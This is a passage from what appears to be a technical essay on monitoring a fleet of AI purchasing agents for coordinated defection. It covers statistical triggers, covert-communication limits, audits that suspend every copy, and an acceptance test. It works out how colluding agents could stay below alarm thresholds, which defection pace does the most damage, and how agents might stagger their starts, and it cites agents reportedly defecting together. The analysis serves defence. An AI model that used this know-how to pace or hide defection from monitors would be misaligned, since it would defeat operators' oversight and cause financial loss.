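A CUSUM can't fully replace a long window, because its running sum tends to fall back toward zero when a rise is less than half the size it is tuned to detect.

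### Whether a cleverer test could do better

The same square root appears in the theory of covert communication, which concerns how much a sender can transmit without a watcher noticing the transmission. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) explains that the longest message a sender can both hide and deliver reliably grows with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. Researchers have found the same law in steganography, the hiding of messages inside pictures or other data.

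*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) assumes a watcher who knows exactly what the channel looks like with and without a transmission, and who uses the best possible statistical test. A small enough message still escapes notice. *Covert Optical Communication* (2014) proves that, for light signals, a sender who tries to exceed the square-root limit is either detected almost surely or can't get the message through. Nobody has to decode a defection, so the second possibility doesn't apply to a fleet.

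An operator therefore can't expect a better test on the same counts to beat the square-root law, but it can reduce the multiplier. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a watcher that first subtracts whatever public activity it can track. The remaining variance then determines how much the sender can hide. If the company can explain three quarters of its honest anomalies, for example by matching them to recorded stock shortages, the unexplained rate b falls from 40 to 10 an hour and the room to hide over 30 days halves to 340. Counting only split requests, which honest agents produce about once a day, leaves room for about 22.

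### Windows in practice

Google's engineers face a similar problem when a web service fails slowly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that may fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days, which is its error budget. An alert that fires when the failure rate over one hour reaches 36 times the permitted rate never fires at a steady 35 times, although that rate uses up the month's budget in 20.5 hours. A rule that waits for ten minutes of continuous failure also misses five-minute outages that recur every ten minutes. Each outage uses almost 12% of the budget, so nine exhaust it without an alert.

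Google recommends monitoring several time windows at once. Engineers get an urgent page if the service uses 2% of its error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and an ordinary work ticket if it uses 10% in three days. A fleet operator can copy this split between urgent pages and ordinary tickets, because at one defection an hour, waiting from Friday evening to Monday morning allows about 60 more defections.

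Google also suggests adding a short window to each long one, so that alerts stop soon after the failures do. This suits a web service, where engineers mainly care about failures that are still happening. An operator looking for defection shouldn't let the short window turn off the long window's alert, because money that agents took last week is still missing even if they have since stopped taking it.

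Nuclear inspectors also work with two time scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone removes enough material for a possible bomb (8 kg for plutonium) in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which they remove it in small amounts over an accounting period. The agency has one inspection goal for the total over the accounting period and another, with more frequent checks, for sudden losses. Large plants always have some discrepancy between their records and their measurements, and the glossary lists hiding a diversion within that discrepancy as a known method of concealment.

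The IAEA times these checks by how soon the material could become a weapon component, which it estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An agent operator could likewise choose its monitoring windows by how soon a defection could cause harm. A thief can use leaked passwords at once, so they call for a window of minutes, while unapproved spending on gloves can wait for the monthly total.

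### When the baseline drifts

The 30-day trigger works only if the company knows how many anomalies honest agents produce. Defectors can add 680 anomalies without setting off the alarm, which is 2.4% of the honest agents' total. If honest agents actually produce 41 anomalies an hour instead of 40, they will probably set off the alarm on their own. If they produce 39, defectors can add 1,400 anomalies instead of 680.

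Thirty earlier days of honest data would fix the average to within about 0.6%, provided nothing changed in the meantime. But new suppliers, new instructions and the time of year all change what honest agents do, and an update to the model can change it overnight. If u is the typical error in the baseline, as a share of it, the company has to allow for that error as well as for chance:

$$H(t)=z\sqrt{bt+(u\,bt)^2}$$

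Over 30 days, about 890 defections can pass undetected if the error is 0.5%, and 2,400 if it is 2%. The term that comes from the error grows in proportion to time, so beyond a certain length, a longer window hardly reduces the number of defections that can pass per hour. For a 2% error, that point comes after about 60 hours, and at least zub = 3.2 defections an hour can pass however long the window is.

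*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) studies data whose normal behaviour drifts and isn't precisely known, such as infection counts or signals from approaching aircraft. The detector is designed for the least favourable case, the normal behaviour that looks most like a change. For the fleet, if the honest rate could be anything from 38 to 42 an hour, the company would set its limit for 42. That keeps false alarms rare throughout the range, but if the true rate is 38, about 3,600 defections a month could occur without exceeding the limit.

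Recalculating the baseline from recent data has the same weakness as the first draft of Ethereum's outage penalty. If the company resets its baseline every month to the previous month's total, the count can rise 2% a month without exceeding the allowed margin and be 27% higher after a year. The company should also compare each month with a fixed reference period and ask for an explanation of the whole difference.

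Defection is also harder to detect when honest copies react alike. If shared reactions make the hourly count ten times as variable, but each hour is independent of the next, the room for undetected defection rises tenfold and still grows with the square root of the number of hours. A shortage that lasts all month is worse because its effect doesn't average out, so it acts like an error in the baseline.

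### Agents that start at different times

The defections considered so far were single acts. Agents might instead start at different times and then keep defecting, which leaves evidence in their individual records. Chan simulated this with 100 streams. The first shifted in period 1, the second in period 2 and so on, and each stayed shifted. All the rules had a false-alarm interval of about 5,000 periods. The table shows the average number of periods from the first shift to the alarm, with a standard error of at most 0.2.

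| Shift per stream, in standard deviations | Summed CUSUMs | Chan's modified sum | Mixture rule, p₀ = 0.1 | Mixture rule, p₀ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| 1.0 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 1.3 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

(The modified sum has its own constant p₀, here 0.3.)

Summing each agent's own CUSUM suits staggered starts because each running total has its own starting point. Suppose one agent starts defecting on day 1 and another on day 8, and each day adds 0.5 to an agent's total if it defects and subtracts 0.5 if it is honest. By day 14, the first agent's CUSUM is about 7 and the second's is about 3.5, for a sum of 10.5. A rule that assumes a common start would reach only about 7, whether it counts from day 1, when the second agent's honest week cancels its week of defection, or from day 8, which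 leaves out the first agent's first week of defection.

Because of that freedom, every honest agent's total also reflects its own most suspicious stretch, which adds noise. In Chan's results the two effects nearly balance. At a shift of 0.5, summing the CUSUMs clearly beats the mixture rule with p₀ = 0.1 but only matches it with p₀ = 0.3. At larger shifts, the mixture rule with p₀ = 0.3 is better. Halme and Koivunen also say that the sum works well when streams change at different times, though its theoretical guarantee is weaker than that of more elaborate rules. The sum is easier to compute, which may matter more to an operator than the small difference in delay.

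Staggering gained the group little in these simulations. With a shift of 1, the better mixture rule raised the alarm after 10.4 periods, when about ten agents had started defecting, for a total of roughly 60 agent-periods. If ten agents start together, the same rule takes 5.6 periods, or 56 agent-periods. Spreading the starts further apart wouldn't help much either, because a lone agent that keeps defecting gets caught after about 33 periods.

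Short episodes are harder to add up. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives an example in which three streams show brief signals one after another, without overlap. The sum of ordinary CUSUMs drops between signals, while a modified version holds its value until the next signal arrives and then continues to rise. Holding the value preserves more noise, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm probability rises from 13 to 17.5.

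If a cause reaches agents in a known order, the operator can use that order to detect the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, describes a procedure that accounts for how long a change takes to reach each stream. Accounting for these delays helps most when the signal is weak. The purchasing company might align data from its sites by when each site first read a suspect file. The review also describes a rule for detecting a change in at least η streams, which drops the η − 1 highest CUSUMs and sums the rest. An operator could use this rule to keep a few badly faulty agents from triggering an alarm meant for mass defection.

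None of these rules works well against an agent that splits only one order. Its own record contains just one unremarkable pair, so the company has to rely on the long total or examine the order closely.

### Audits that suspend every copy

An audit here is a later inspection of records chosen at random. An auditor might compare an order with the site's original request and the supplier's invoice. If each defection has a probability q of being found, independently of the others, the chance that k defections all escape notice is

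$$(1-q)^k$$

and the expected number up to the first finding is 1/q. With q = 1%, that is 100 defections, and 300 escape notice with a probability of about 5%.

These numbers don't depend on how long the defections take or how many agents take part. A group that spreads 300 defections over a year instead of a week has the same 5% chance of escaping the auditors.

This works only if the suspension covers every copy. If 1,000 agents each split one order and a finding stops only the agent involved, the auditors catch about ten agents that have already finished, and the company loses almost the full €1.5 million. If the first finding suspends all the agents, the expected loss is about €150,000. Suspending them all is reasonable because they share weights, so what one copy did is evidence about the others. Ethereum's correlation penalty also links offenders' penalties, but only if the network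 slashes them within about 18 days of one another.

Audits take time, and the agents continue until the result arrives. At a pace of r defections an hour and an audit delay of d hours, the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{q}+rd$$

With a two-day delay, if one agent defects every hour, the number of defectors reaches about 148. If 25 defect every hour, it reaches 1,300, and nearly all of them defect during the delay.

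Auditing 1% of this fleet's anomalies means inspecting about ten a day, or 290 a month. If the auditor mistakes one honest order in a thousand for a defection, the company suspends 10,000 honest agents about every three and a half months. It could ask for a second opinion on the same order, which adds to d, or wait for a second finding before suspending the fleet. Waiting doubles the expected number of defections to 200, with a 5% chance that about 470 occur without triggering a suspension. A compromise is to hold suspect orders after one finding, audit far more of them for a day, and suspend the fleet if there is a second finding.

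Auditors, like monitors, can have blind spots. If there is a 10% chance that they never recognise what the agents are doing, the probability that all 300 defections escape detection rises from 5% to about 14%. The agents also shouldn't be able to predict which orders an auditor will inspect.

### The pace that does the most damage

Audits limit the total number of defections when a group defects slowly, but a fast group can defect many times before an audit catches it. Pooled triggers work better against fast groups. A group that adds 0.3 defections an hour hardly affects the hourly trigger and has only about a one-in-four chance of tripping the 30-day trigger within a year, by which time it has defected 2,600 times. Audits would be expected to stop the same group after about 114 defections.

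Somewhere between slow and fast is the pace that suits the group best. To find it, let h be the probability that the hourly count passes its limit, which rises with r. Ignoring the 30-day trigger, the expected time until either the hourly trigger or an audit exposes the group is approximately

$$\frac{1-e^{-hd}}{h}+\frac{e^{-hd}}{h+qr}$$

The first term covers the hours before any audit can produce results, and the second covers the time after that. Multiplying by r gives the number of defections. The last column of the table also includes the 30-day trigger, which makes only a small difference.

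| Defections per hour | Hourly trigger alone | 30-day trigger alone | Audits alone, two-day delay | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5,400 | 680 | 200 | 190 |
| 4 | 3,400 | 680 | 290 | 280 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 680 | 480 | 380 |
| 15 | 180 | 680 | 820 | 180 |
| 25 | 55 | 680 | 1,300 | 55 |

The worst pace is about eight an hour, which is too slow for the hourly trigger to catch quickly and fast enough to do a lot of damage while an audit is under way. At that pace the group defects about 380 times, for €570,000 of unapproved spending. (At several hundred an hour the loss rises again because of the response time, which is where the hourly cap on orders helps.)

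If auditors report within one day instead of two, the worst case falls to about 250. Alternatively, the company could add a trigger on the last 24 hours, which allows up to 124 extra anomalies. By a similar calculation, this lowers the worst case to roughly 200, even with the two-day audit delay. The 30-day trigger is the remaining safeguard if the auditors have a blind spot, although it seems almost redundant in this table.

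### Would agents stagger their defection?

Deliberate staggering is difficult because the agents need both patience and a common schedule. To be patient, they must value a gain next month nearly as much as a gain today. An agent that exists only for one short task can't benefit from a later gain unless it cares about what later copies achieve. The agents need a schedule because identical copies that reason identically will tend to pick the same moment. To spread out, they need a way to assign turns and some confidence that the others will keep to theirs.

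Agents with separate goals have a reason to break such a schedule. Suppose each purchasing agent wants parts only for its own site, and one finding suspends them all. At a 1% audit rate, the hundredth agent in line has a 37% chance of getting its turn before the first finding, the three-hundredth about 5%, and the thousandth less than one in 20,000. Agents far down the list therefore do better by defecting immediately. The agents ahead of them can predict this, so they have reason to hurry too, like depositors who fear a bank will close. The slow defection then becomes a fast one, which the hourly trigger catches.

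The little evidence there is suggests that agents tend to defect at around the same time. Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in METR's account of the July attack, most of the agents already on the message board quickly joined in. Neither group of agents was trying to stay below a trigger, so this is weak evidence about agents that are.

Copies that share one goal have no such reason to hurry. If all thousand agents want the same total, it doesn't matter to them which ones act before the suspension. They would choose whichever pace gives the group the most under the defences in place. With audits, the triggers and no cap on orders, all thousand could split an order during a one-hour response, whereas the best slow pace gives them about 380 split orders. If the company caps second orders at 30 an hour, the slow pace becomes the better choice.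 An operator who strengthens only the defence against sudden defection may therefore encourage these agents to defect slowly instead.

Defection can also be staggered without anyone planning it. Agents come across a misleading supplier page on different days, or sites pick up a bad tip from a shared file whenever they happen to open it. Agents that never consider the halt won't rush to act before it. Unplanned staggering seems more likely than planned staggering in present fleets. The triggers and audits don't depend on the motive, so preparing for unplanned staggering now would also give the company much of what it would need against the planned kind.

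### An acceptance test

Before relying on the breaker, the company can test whether it limits the loss at every pace, not only the two or three that someone thought of. It adds artificial defections to recorded logs from honest periods and runs the triggers and simulated audits on the result. Three things vary:

| Variable | Values to try |
| --- | --- |
| Number of defecting agents | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 |
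| Spread of start times | All at once, one hour, one day, 30 days, 90 days |
| Rate per agent | Once only, once a day, once an hour |

That makes 75 combinations. Chan used 500 simulated trials for each estimate, and the same number here would usually give the average loss to within about 5%. For each combination, the company records the loss up to the completed stop, using response times from its stand-down drills. The test result is the largest of these losses, because a group that chooses its pace may choose the one that causes the most loss.

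The largest loss can fall between the listed values. With the three controls above, a company that tested only one and 25 defections an hour would record totals of about 145 and 55, and would miss the total of 380 at eight an hour. After the first round, it should therefore test more values around the worst combination until the loss stops rising.

The company has to fix all the thresholds before the test and count the false alarms from all the triggers together. Otherwise it could pass by making the breaker so sensitive that nobody would leave it on. The logs should include shortages, holidays and at least one model change, and the company should repeat the test with the baseline wrong by 2% in each direction. Some defections should begin just after a restart. Halme and Koivunen found in a simulation of single-stream rules that detection delays were longest when the change came at the start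 of monitoring, because the running totals were furthest from the threshold then.

A good report of the result states the amount, the period, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) does this for a method of monitoring nuclear reactors from outside. Its test can detect the loss of 73 kg of plutonium in 90 days with 95% probability, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The paper compares this with the IAEA's goal of 8 kg, which shows how far the method falls short by itself. Reported the same way, the fleet's 30-day trigger detects 960 defections in 30 days with 95% probability. The figure of 680 corresponds to a probability of only 50%.

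Suppose the purchasing company can afford to lose €500,000. With a two-day audit delay, the worst pace costs it €570,000 on average, so the breaker fails the test. With a one-day delay, the average falls to about €375,000, but in one case in twenty the worst pace still costs about €690,000 or more. If the company needs to keep losses below €500,000 in almost every case, it has to add the one-day trigger or audit more orders, and run the test again.
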